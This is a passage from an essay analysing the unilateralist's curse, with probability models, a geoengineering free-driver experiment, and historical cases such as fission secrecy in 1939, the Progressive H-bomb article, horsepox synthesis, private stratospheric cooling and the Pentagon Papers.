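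Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V is negative. A party holds back unless its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each party holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

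If V is −1 and the errors follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then the harm is about as large as a typical error. The unit is arbitrary, because the percentages below depend only on the size of the harm relative to the errors. A single party mistakes the initiative for a good one 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one party makes this mistake is 49.9 per cent with four parties, which Bostrom and colleagues round up to "passing 50%", and 57.8 per cent with five. It is 96.8 per cent with twenty, the number of nations in their invented case about cooling the planet.

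If the errors are twice as large, a single party goes wrong 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of five parties goes wrong 84 per cent of the time. Wider disagreement raises the risk by itself, even if the estimates are right on average. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks this makes the curse worse for disasters that are very unlikely but extremely harmful. There is little data on such disasters, so people rely on models, and different models lead them to very different views. One of his examples is the flu research discussed above.

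Greater harm makes mistaken action less likely, because it is easier to recognise. With errors of the original size, the chance that at least one of five parties will act is 10.9 per cent for an initiative worth −2, and 0.7 per cent for one worth −3. The curse therefore weakens as the harm grows relative to the errors. With a new technology, however, the errors may be as large as the stakes, so the curse may still be strong even when the harm is great.

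### The highest estimate and the average

The five parties would make a much better decision if they combined their judgements. In his jury theorem of 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that each member is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly and the members err independently. In the example above, each party is right 84.1 per cent of the time, and a majority of five would be right 96.9 per cent of the time.

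Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of this theorem, which they state in terms of the group's average estimate. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in an average. But when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, not the average. The more estimates there are, the further the highest one tends to be above the true value.

| Number of parties | Chance that the highest estimate is above zero | Chance that the average estimate is above zero | Typical error of the highest estimate |
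|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 7.9% | +0.56 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 2.3% | +1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 1.3% | +1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 0.08% | +1.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | less than 0.001% | +1.87 |

All the figures are for an initiative worth −1 with standard normal errors, and the last column gives the error's mean. With twenty parties, the most optimistic one will on average put the value at about +0.87. The initiative looks clearly worthwhile to that party, even though the twenty together have enough information to be almost certain that it is harmful.

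### When any party can veto

The same arithmetic applies to spoiling, with the signs reversed. Suppose an initiative is worth +1 and any of five parties can veto it. If each approves with probability 84.1 per cent, all five approve only 42 per cent of the time. The good initiative is blocked more often than not, even though every party wants what is best and is usually right.

Economists had described both halves of this problem decades earlier, as a question about how to organise a firm. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares organisations in which either of two reviewers can approve a project with organisations in which both must. If each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability p, the organisation accepts it with probability p(2 − p) when one approval is enough and p² when both are required. With the figures from the example, an organisation that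 requires one approval accepts 97 per cent of good projects and 29 per cent of bad ones, while one that requires both accepts 71 per cent of the good and 2.5 per cent of the bad.

Neither arrangement is better in general. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) finds the same trade-off in larger groups. When a committee of a given size requires more of its members to agree, it approves fewer bad projects but also turns down more good ones. The possible rules range from letting any one member act alone to letting any one member veto, with majority voting in between.

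### Shared errors and unequal judgement

The formula treats the parties' errors as independent, but in practice they rarely are. Laboratories rely on the same journals, hire from the same universities and use the same models. If all five parties make exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful action falls to 15.9 per cent, the same as for a single party. If half the variance of each party's error is shared by all five and the other half is independent, the chance is about 41 per cent.

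Parties with shared errors tend to be wrong together, which weakens the curse but also makes it less useful to pool their judgements. When half the variance in their errors is shared, the average of five estimates is above zero 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the errors are independent.

They also make it hard to tell how many separate judgements there are. In a comment on the blog post *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good*, one reader imagines that 90 per cent of a population take their opinion from the same guru, while the other 10 per cent follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. Most people agree with the guru, but together they have contributed only one judgement, fewer than the minority. Something similar may be true of AI, where Field's survey found that opinions tended to form two clusters. If the people in each cluster make much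 the same errors, the N in the formula could be closer to two than to the number of companies.

The parties may also differ in how well they judge. If there are four parties whose errors are half the usual size, the chance that at least one goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 is 8.8 per cent. Adding a fifth party whose errors are twice the usual size raises the chance to 36.9 per cent. The fifth party would have only one vote in five if the group decided together, but it accounts for most of the danger when anyone can act alone. It is therefore not very reassuring that most parties in a field judge well.

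Armstrong questions another assumption, that one party's decision settles the matter. He describes a researcher who screens molecules by computer and finds one that might treat malaria but has possible side effects. Many other people are screening molecules, so this researcher may well be the most hopeful of them. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because a drug has to get through many later stages designed to catch side effects.

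Armstrong thinks institutions often adapted to the curse before anyone named it. He expects it to matter most for extreme risks, for new technologies and in areas that governments regulate badly. His example of bad regulation is lead in petrol, because governments in the 1920s could not efficiently detect and control the pollution. This seems right, and it narrows the claim. The formula describes cases where one party's decision affects everyone else without any further check, as with a published method or a released organism, but not a molecule at the start of a drug trial.

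### Who acquires the means to act

People who think a technology is dangerous often do not acquire the means to build it, so those able to act tend to be optimists. Bostrom and colleagues say this makes it harder to decide who should have a vote. This tendency also makes the number N easy to get wrong.

Suppose twenty laboratories could learn to make a dangerous virus. Each estimates the value of doing so and learns the technique only if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, about three of the twenty will learn it on average. An outsider who counts the laboratories with the technique will find three, all in favour of using it. Their agreement is not a sign that the technique is safe, because the seventeen that disagreed never learned it and so were not counted. With N = 3, the formula gives a 40 per cent chance that someone acts. The correct N is twenty, because all twenty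 made an estimate and any of them would have acted on a favourable one. That raises the chance to 96.8 per cent.

Some people take up a dangerous subject because they are worried about it, and people who work with a technology may come to judge it more accurately than outsiders do. Both would offset part of the effect, but nobody can rule it out by pointing to the good sense of those who already have the technology.

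### How often the initiatives are harmful

All these figures apply only to harmful initiatives. If nearly all initiatives are good, there may be little reason to worry about the few bad ones that go ahead, and much to lose by making people more cautious.

The formulas in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* allow for this by including the share of projects that are good. Suppose there are 100 initiatives, each worth either +1 or −1, and half are good. Five parties acting separately will carry out nearly all of the 50 good ones and about 29 of the bad ones, for a net gain of 21. A single party deciding for everyone would carry out 42 good ones and 8 bad ones, for a net gain of 34. But if 90 of the 100 are good, the five separate parties gain 84 and the single party gains 74, because it turns down more of the good initiatives.

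The two arrangements do equally well when about 73 per cent of initiatives are good. If a bad initiative does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, and is no easier to recognise, separate action is better only when more than about 96 per cent are good. So there is much more reason to worry about the curse with pathogens than with most inventions.

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs. It lists people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved Americans to freedom, and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It also argues that much already discourages such people, including loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything.

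A list of heroes is a poor way to estimate how often people who act alone do good, because it leaves out everyone whose bold idea failed or did harm. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may be easier to remember because they were rarer and more extreme than the failures. But they concede that it is not at all clear whether more conformity would have improved history, and their argument does not depend on that claim. If earlier societies discouraged independent action too much, the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of it.

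The blog post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says the potential harms are already widely understood, so altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. The dispute over ferret flu counts against this, since both sides understood the potential harm but still disagreed about how likely it was.

### When the parties want different things

The model of the curse assumes that everyone wants the same thing and somebody makes a mistake, but a similar pattern arises when nobody is mistaken and the parties want different things. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, uses the example of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Rough estimates put the cost at about eight billion dollars a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford by itself. Efforts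 to cut greenhouse gas emissions suffer from free riders, who leave the expense to others. Cooling is instead vulnerable to what Weitzman calls a free driver, a country that sets the temperature for everyone to suit itself.

In his model, country i prefers a level of cooling x_i. If the actual level y is higher than that, each of its citizens loses λ for every unit of excess. If it is lower, each loses 1 − λ for every unit of shortfall. He takes λ to be more than a half, since too much cooling is probably more dangerous than too little. Cooling costs nothing and other countries cannot reverse it. Whoever wants the most will therefore go on adding particles until satisfied, and the outcome is

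y = max(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

The level of cooling that minimizes the world's total losses is lower. At that level, a share 1 − λ of the world's people want that much cooling or less. Weitzman suggests setting λ at three quarters, so that the share is one quarter, and he designs a voting rule to reach this level.

Suppose five countries with equal populations prefer levels of cooling of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The best level is 1, where the five countries' losses per citizen add up to 4. If each country acts on its own, they end up at 10, where the losses add up to 24.75 and only one country gets the level it prefers. Doing nothing would be much better, with losses of 4.25. Weitzman notes that with other numbers, too much cooling could still be better than none.

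In both free driving and the curse, the party most eager to act determines the outcome, but better information would correct the curse and not necessarily free driving. If the five parties in the earlier model learned the true value of the initiative, they would all agree not to pursue it. The country that wants a level of 10 could know everything about the climate and still want 10. A party that acts because of the curse will regret it after seeing the results, while a free driver will not.

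Disputes can involve both different needs and mistaken judgements. A country that faces flooding may need more cooling than its neighbours, and may also be too hopeful about the side effects. Its neighbours could use evidence to correct its optimism, but they would have to bargain over the difference in needs.

### A laboratory test of free driving

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's prediction on 144 students in Bologna. The students worked in pairs, and each pair acted as one country, but the instructions called the activity "production" and never mentioned the climate. In every round a pair received 150 tokens and could produce up to 15 units at 4 tokens each. It then lost 10 tokens for every unit by which its group's total differed from its own ideal, which was 2, 6 or 10. In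 the main part of the experiment, groups of six pairs, two with each ideal, played 15 rounds. Everybody knew all these numbers, so they could not honestly disagree about the facts.

A group earns most when its total is 6. The theory predicts a total of 10, because a pair whose ideal is 10 gains 10 tokens for every extra unit and pays only 4, and the other pairs cannot take units away. The groups' average total was 9.8. They earned 82 per cent of the highest possible amount, a little less than the predicted 87 per cent. The pairs with an ideal of 10 produced 86 per cent of the units and earned about 65 per cent more than the pairs with an ideal of 2.

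In half the sessions, pairs could also produce negative units, the equivalent of warming the planet back up. In theory, this brings the total down to 6, but pairs at the two extremes spend heavily on cancelling each other out, and groups earn 67 per cent of the maximum. The average total was close to the prediction, at 5.97, but groups earned only 34 per cent because the total varied widely from round to round. It was exactly 6 in just 4.4 per cent of cases, zero or less in about 23 per cent, and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. These swings cost the groups twice as much as the wasted effort did. They became smaller as the players gained experience, but never stopped.

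The power to undo others' actions made everyone worse off on average, even the pairs that wanted the least cooling and seemed to have the most to gain from it.

The experiment had only six groups of six under each set of rules, and the pairs could not talk to one another. Abatayo and colleagues expect that communication would improve the results. Real countries could also threaten to retaliate in other ways, which might restrain a free driver. The experiment is still good evidence that the party keenest to act sets the outcome when acting is cheap and nobody can reverse it. None of the students had misjudged anything, so it is not evidence for the unilateralist's curse.

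### Do people behave as the model assumes?

No published experiment appears to test the curse directly. Such a test would give each participant a private and unreliable clue to the value of some action, let any one of them take the action on behalf of all, and pay everyone according to its true value. It would be useful mainly for checking one assumption about behaviour, since the arithmetic hardly needs testing.

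The model assumes that each party acts on its own estimate without considering what the others' inaction implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that applies game theory to the problem, points out that a fully rational party would consider this. The party's decision makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead, in which case the others have probably seen reasons not to. A party that took this into account would act only if its estimate were some way above zero.

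People often fail to make this kind of inference in a related game. A company is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its seller, but only the seller knows its value. The seller accepts a bid only if it is at least what the company is worth to him, so his acceptance suggests that the company is worth less than the buyer would otherwise expect. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines a version of this game that Holt and Sherman ran in 1994. In one design, the company was worth between 1.50 and 6.00 to the seller. A buyer who takes into account what acceptance implies should bid 3.00, while one who ignores it will bid 3.56. The participants bid even more than 3.56.

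Overconfidence alone does not explain the result. In another design, where the company was worth between 0.50 and 1.00, a buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals will bid too little, 0.81 instead of 1.00. Participants bid even less than 0.81. In both designs, they erred in the direction expected of buyers who ignore what acceptance reveals, which suggests that they were ignoring it.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, published in 2000, in which individuals did respond to the less obvious implications of a rule requiring unanimous verdicts, although the theory was worse at predicting the verdicts of whole groups. It also cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who found that firms in federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse. But a firm that bids regularly loses money on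 its mistakes and can learn from them, whereas a laboratory deciding whether to publish a dangerous method may face such a choice only once, and most of the harm from a mistake will fall on other people.

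## What happened when one party went ahead

No experiment has tested the unilateralist's curse directly, so the best evidence of how people behave in a unilateralist situation comes from history. This section covers five episodes: the publication of work on nuclear fission in 1939, a magazine's account of the hydrogen bomb, the rebuilding of an extinct virus, private attempts to cool the planet, and the leak of the Pentagon Papers. For each, it helps to know who else could have acted, what the acting party believed, whom it consulted, and what followed. It also matters whether the act came from a mistaken estimate, a private interest, or different values, since better information would correct only the first.

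### Nuclear fission: a request for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, began looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron striking one atom made it give off two neutrons, those could strike two more atoms, and this chain reaction might grow into an explosion. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to trace what Szilard did next. He patented the idea to gain some control over how others used it, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves, in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. The patent also made them suspect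 that he was after money.

At the end of 1938, scientists in Germany found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep further work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men were refugees from fascism, and they knew the same physics. As Szilard remembered it, they also agreed that they should be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

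A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough new neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he rightly believed was working on fission. He said that physicists in New York might soon ask for secrecy, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed the idea had been dropped. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

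The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but after a long argument with Szilard and Edward Teller he agreed to go along with the majority, and he asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results. The main thing the plan still lacked was French agreement.

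Joliot's group feared Hitler too, but had several reasons to refuse. They thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away, whereas nuclear power seemed close, and they might not get the money to develop it if others published first. Joliot also believed in open exchange among scientists of all countries. The group doubted that the pact would hold, since as far as they knew its only backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia circle. They were also sure that private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union. In addition, an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already found the crucial neutrons in February. Szilard cabled to explain the mistake, but Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now".

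In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the Ministry of Education and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. According to Weart, the French results set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

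Joliot's decision mixed all three kinds of reason. He cared about openness, had a stake in being first, and misjudged both how near a bomb was and how many people were about to publish. He and Fermi believed that laboratories everywhere were trying to detect these neutrons, but only their own two groups were doing such experiments. Under the curse, a party has more reason for caution when many others could act, but Joliot's group drew the opposite conclusion. In *Spencer Weart's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian sums up their answer to Szilard as a belief that everybody would soon know anyway. He also thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

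It is hard to say whether the publication did harm. The German programme never produced a bomb. Scientists in Britain discovered that a bomb would need only pounds of the right kind of uranium, and the Americans learned this from them. Joliot's paper may therefore have sped up the development of nuclear weapons, mainly by Germany's enemies.

### Rotblat's change of mind

Bostrom and colleagues use another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, as an example. Rotblat, a Pole, realised in 1939 that fission could lead to an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, in the philosophers' words, "unilaterally triggered the United Kingdom's atomic bomb project".

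That claim is too strong. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, Rotblat asked James Chadwick, who headed his laboratory in Liverpool, for permission to work on the question in November 1939. Thomson had decided to warn the government months before that. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were already studying the question independently, and their 1940 memorandum concluded that a bomb was likely to work. Rotblat did some of the early research, but he did not know that the government had a committee on the subject, because he was not a British citizen.

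Rotblat's silence was also shorter than the usual story suggests. According to *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025), he told his old teacher Ludwik Wertenstein in August 1939, before the war, that he believed a uranium bomb was feasible, and then repeated the argument to Chadwick. Telling two trusted colleagues is much milder than publishing, since either could have talked him out of going further.

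Rotblat's values seem to have changed less than his estimates. He hated the idea of a bomb throughout, but in 1939 he came to think that the Allies needed one to deter Hitler. By late 1944 he was working on it at Los Alamos, and it had become clear that the Germans had given up on building their own. He asked to leave. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) explained his reasons publicly for the first time, but Brown, his biographer, warns that the circumstances were far more complicated than that. Even so, Rotblat was willing to work on a weapon he hated while he thought the Germans were trying to build one, and he wanted to stop when he learned that they were not.

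### The censorship of 1940

The secrecy Szilard wanted came a year late. Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but the United States was neutral and its journals kept publishing fission research. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper on how to build a reactor and held it back. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he did keep it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request.

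German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publication of the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence in the episode that one act of restraint mattered, although its effect depended on a German error that nobody in New York could have foreseen.

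The next leak came in June 1940, when Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported making neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. A physicist at Princeton had already worked out where that step led and had delayed his own paper at Szilard's request. McMillan and Abelson did not connect their work with fission, and an agreement to withhold research cannot restrain people who don't realize it covers their work.

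Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to set up a voluntary system. Breit chaired a small committee on uranium under the National Academy of Sciences. He wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. The committee would approve harmless papers, pass the rest to a limited number of researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed about fission. The government took no part. Its own uranium committee had done nothing about secrecy, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings had suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

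Fear was a major reason the agreement succeeded. France was collapsing, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such scheme. The agreement had also become easier to maintain. Scientists in the warring countries were already silent, so it had to hold in only one large scientific community. Editors could now stop a paper even if its author objected, whereas in 1939 a single unconvinced group had been enough to defeat the plan.

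### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 an American court tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine that was unconvinced of the danger, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A handful of governments knew the mechanism, and none had revealed it. The writer, an activist named Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources.

The magazine's staff had thought about the harm. According to Bostrom and colleagues, they believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite, and that this mattered more than the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build hydrogen bombs. Morland later wrote that even in democracies, voters had no idea what weapons their governments were developing in secret.

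The editors knew that others disagreed. In March officials met them and offered to rewrite the article without its secret parts. The editors refused, and the Department of Energy sued. The Secretary of Defense told the court that publication would substantially increase the risk that hydrogen bombs would spread. The editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the United States.

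People who understood the bomb were divided as well. Morland recalls in his introduction to *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that the judge relied on an affidavit from Hans Bethe, one of the century's most eminent physicists, when he ordered the magazine not to publish. Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California, became the main witness for the magazine. The order held for six months. The government then dropped the case because the information was available from other sources, and the article appeared (Parker, 2023).

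If a freelance writer could work out the mechanism from public sources, so could a determined government, and the article revealed less to such a government than the officials feared. The lawsuit may have revealed more, by suggesting that Morland had got something right. A government would also need much more than theory to build a working weapon. India said in 1998 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, but there is no clear evidence that the article helped.

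Some critics accepted that Morland meant well but still thought he was wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *A bomb that backfired*, a review of his later book, says he meant to help prevent nuclear war and may have done that cause "a monstrous disservice". The editors and the government disagreed about the facts, including how much the article would help a foreign weapons programme, but they disagreed at least as much about how far citizens should have to trust officials with such secrets. Knowing more physics would not have settled the second disagreement, so the case is only partly an example of the curse.

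### An extinct virus, rebuilt

In January 2018 David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues described in *PLOS ONE* how they had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature and is not known to endanger people. Anyone who could rebuild horsepox might also be able to rebuild smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Most people alive today have no immunity to smallpox, because routine vaccination ended once doctors had eradicated the disease.

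Evans gave two main reasons for the work. Tonix, the American company that funded it, hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine. He also wanted to end an argument about whether anyone could bring back a virus of this kind, so that governments would start to plan for it. He thought this had clearly been possible since 2002, when other researchers made poliovirus in a test tube, and that it was dangerous to pretend otherwise.

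His critics included Tom Inglesby, who had helped estimate the risks of the ferret flu experiments, and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz. They replied that a safer smallpox vaccine already existed, so the benefit was small. They also thought a published demonstration makes a task easier for the next person, even if experts already believed it possible. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much the world gained from proof of something specialists suspected, and about who would use that proof.

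Evans disclosed the virus to a World Health Organization committee on smallpox research in November 2016, after he had made it. *PLOS ONE*'s own panel weighed the danger of the paper and approved it.

Gregory Lewis, a physician then working at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2018 whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Several laboratories had the skill to do what Evans did, so the one that went ahead was probably among those that viewed the project most favourably. The same reasoning applies to journals. *Science* and *Nature Communications* had both rejected the paper, but only one journal had to accept it. If each of three journals independently had a one in three chance of accepting a paper that should stay unpublished, the chance that at least one would accept it would be about 70 per cent.

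The reading is plausible, but it assumes that the others held back because they were worried. Other laboratories may have had no sponsor, or no interest in horsepox. *Science* rejected the paper, reportedly because it offered too little new biology to justify the burden of a security review, which is not quite a judgement that publication would do harm. Financial interest also played a part, since Tonix stood to profit from a vaccine. Nobody is known to have misused the work, but if it did make smallpox easier to rebuild, that would become clear only when somebody tried.

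### Private attempts to cool the planet

The first people to try cooling the planet on their own were two entrepreneurs, though the philosophers had imagined a nation doing it. In 2022 Luke Iseman, who founded the company Make Sunsets with Andrew Song, released two weather balloons in Mexico, each with a few grams of sulfur dioxide. The gas forms reflective particles if it reaches the stratosphere, but the balloons had no equipment to show whether it did. Iseman had not asked the Mexican government or the scientists who study the subject. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the launches were partly a provocation, and that it would be morally wrong not to act when the climate was changing so fast.

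The releases were far too small to affect the climate. The company sells "cooling credits" on the claim that one gram of the gas offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Even if that is right, a balloon with a few grams offsets less than one American emits in a year. Cooling the whole planet would require continual releases of particles on a vast scale, which would cost billions of dollars a year. So although almost anyone can release a few grams, perhaps only a few dozen governments could change the planet's temperature.

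The political effects were larger. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the lack of consultation. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them in April 2025. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida followed in 2025. Some researchers who wanted careful, public experiments had warned from the start that the company would discredit their field. If they were right, the harm came from the reaction to the launches and fell on people who broadly shared Iseman's concern about the climate.

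Stardust, a company that former Israeli government scientists founded in 2023, is a more serious prospect. It has been developing its own reflective particle, which it says will be safer than sulfates. In October 2025 it announced it had raised $60 million, and it planned to start outdoor tests in 2026. Its founders say they will cool the planet only if governments ask them to.

That promise would take the final decision out of the company's hands, but the company might need only one willing government. It would also have a financial stake in its own advice. Investors have put 60 million dollars into its particle and will get their money back only if somebody buys it, and the people who know most about the particle's safety work for the company. Stardust's founders may sincerely think the particle is safe, and Iseman may sincerely think his balloons are worthwhile, but they now have businesses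 that depend on those judgements, which will make them harder to revise.

### The Pentagon Papers

Most people would now defend Daniel Ellsberg's leak of a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg was an analyst who had worked on the history, which showed that successive governments had misled the public and that, as Bostrom and colleagues put it, the military situation was hopeless. He began copying it in 1969. He first offered it to members of Congress, who would not release it, and then gave it to the *New York Times*, which began publishing extracts in June 1971. The government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the material, but the Supreme Court ruled against it within weeks. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg with crimes that could have put him in prison for the rest of his life, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

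Other people with clearance to read the Pentagon Papers could also have leaked them. Presumably most thought a leak would do more harm than good. On a simple reading of the principle of conformity, Ellsberg should have imagined a vote among them, expected to lose it and kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this looks like the wrong result. They suggest that the imagined vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers released.

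This reply works for Ellsberg, but it gives a lot of discretion to whoever chooses the voters. Ellsberg could include the American public, which had an obvious claim to know about the war. A scientist with a dangerous method could likewise imagine a public that favours openness, but that public doesn't know what the method is and could learn it only through the disclosure it is supposed to be voting on. Bostrom and colleagues notice this difficulty in their working paper and suggest that the scientist imagine how outsiders would vote if they had the information and nobody else did.

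The working paper also raises a broader worry that the published article leaves out. A norm against acting alone makes it easier for any group to hold together, including groups that are already powerful. The philosophers imagine a cartel of mafia bosses. Any boss could break up the cartel by leaving, and society is better off if each follows his own judgement. Officials who keep an embarrassing history secret are not a mafia, but they too may have reasons other than the common good.

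Ellsberg risked prison, so self-interest cannot explain what he did. He also tried to limit the harm by withholding the volumes on peace negotiations from the newspapers, so as not to disrupt the talks. He differed from his colleagues mainly over what officials owe the public, and perhaps over whether the leak would shorten the war. American troops stayed until 1973, and historians still argue about how much difference the leak made. It is therefore easier to defend on democratic grounds than as a way of shortening the war.

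### The objection from history

Ellsberg is one of many people whom later generations admire for defying their peers. The blog post discussed above that defends acting alone emphasizes this. If progress has usually come from such people, the world would have lost a great deal had everyone followed a principle of deferring more.

In their working paper, the philosophers themselves acknowledged that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun, and they called this implication embarrassing. In a footnote, they gave reasons to doubt that Galileo faced a true unilateralist situation, since it is unclear that many others could have done what he did, or that everyone involved was concerned only with the common good. The published version omits the Galileo example but keeps the one about Ellsberg.

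Similar doubts apply to the blog post's other heroes. One is Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. His opponents did not share his aims, so his defiance isn't evidence about honest disagreement over the best means to a shared aim. Another is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. His achievement was to hold back when others might have reported an attack. The post also cites hand-washing in hospitals, which differed from publishing a dangerous method because a hospital that tried it could count the deaths and stop if they rose.

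People also confuse defying custom with acting alone. In 1939 physicists normally published their results. Joliot and Fermi were following that custom, and Szilard broke with it by urging everyone to wait. Thomas Austin was also following the fashion of his day. A person can set off a disaster while doing what his profession expects, and it may take a nonconformist to object. The historical case for dissenters therefore partly supports people who, like Szilard, call for restraint.

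The objection still has some force, because some admired people acted on their own judgement for the common good, against colleagues who shared that aim. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that the unilateralist's curse may have offset a tendency to defer too much.

Whether the principle would help today depends on whether people still defer too much. The working paper compares removing only one of two opposite biases to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other. The philosophers think the pressure to defer may have weakened in science, where honours now go to original work and to whoever is first. Joliot's worry in 1939 about losing money and credit to faster rivals supports this view. The pressure is much stronger in a government department, where dissent can end a career or lead to prison.

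Bostrom and colleagues gave another reply in 2013, which they later left out. They said humanity may simply have been lucky, like a gambler who bets foolishly and wins. Luck could explain even centuries of success, they argued, because the many separate bets may really have been one large bet on science and innovation, which humanity happened to win.

On its own this is a weak defence, because someone could use it to dismiss any amount of favourable evidence. It is more convincing when disasters are rare. Suppose that each of 100 initiatives has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 and otherwise gains 1. Each loses about 9 on average, so nobody should undertake any of them. Yet there is a 90 per cent chance that all 100 will turn out well, and a historian would then find only successes.

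Five cases cannot settle the matter. They are famous because somebody acted and others argued about it, while a laboratory that found something dangerous and kept quiet leaves little trace. Most of the cases also lack an agreed verdict, although Ellsberg's leak more or less has one. The effect of Joliot's paper depends on how the race for the bomb would otherwise have gone, and we may not know for decades whether the horsepox paper did more good than harm.

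Even if none of these cases had proved harmful, so few would prove little. If five initiatives were picked at random and all proved beneficial, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as 45 per cent, by the same reasoning that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections. In the earlier example of initiatives that can do ten times as much harm as good, acting separately was better only if fewer than about 4 per cent were harmful. To be reasonably confident that the share is that low, we would need a random sample of about 74 initiatives, none of them harmful.

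The cases are more useful as evidence of how people make such decisions. *The Progressive*'s editors heard objections from officials and, through the court, from one of the best physicists alive. Colleagues who feared the same enemy asked Joliot directly to wait. Both went ahead, but Joliot didn't know how many other physicists had already agreed to wait.

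## Consulting others before acting

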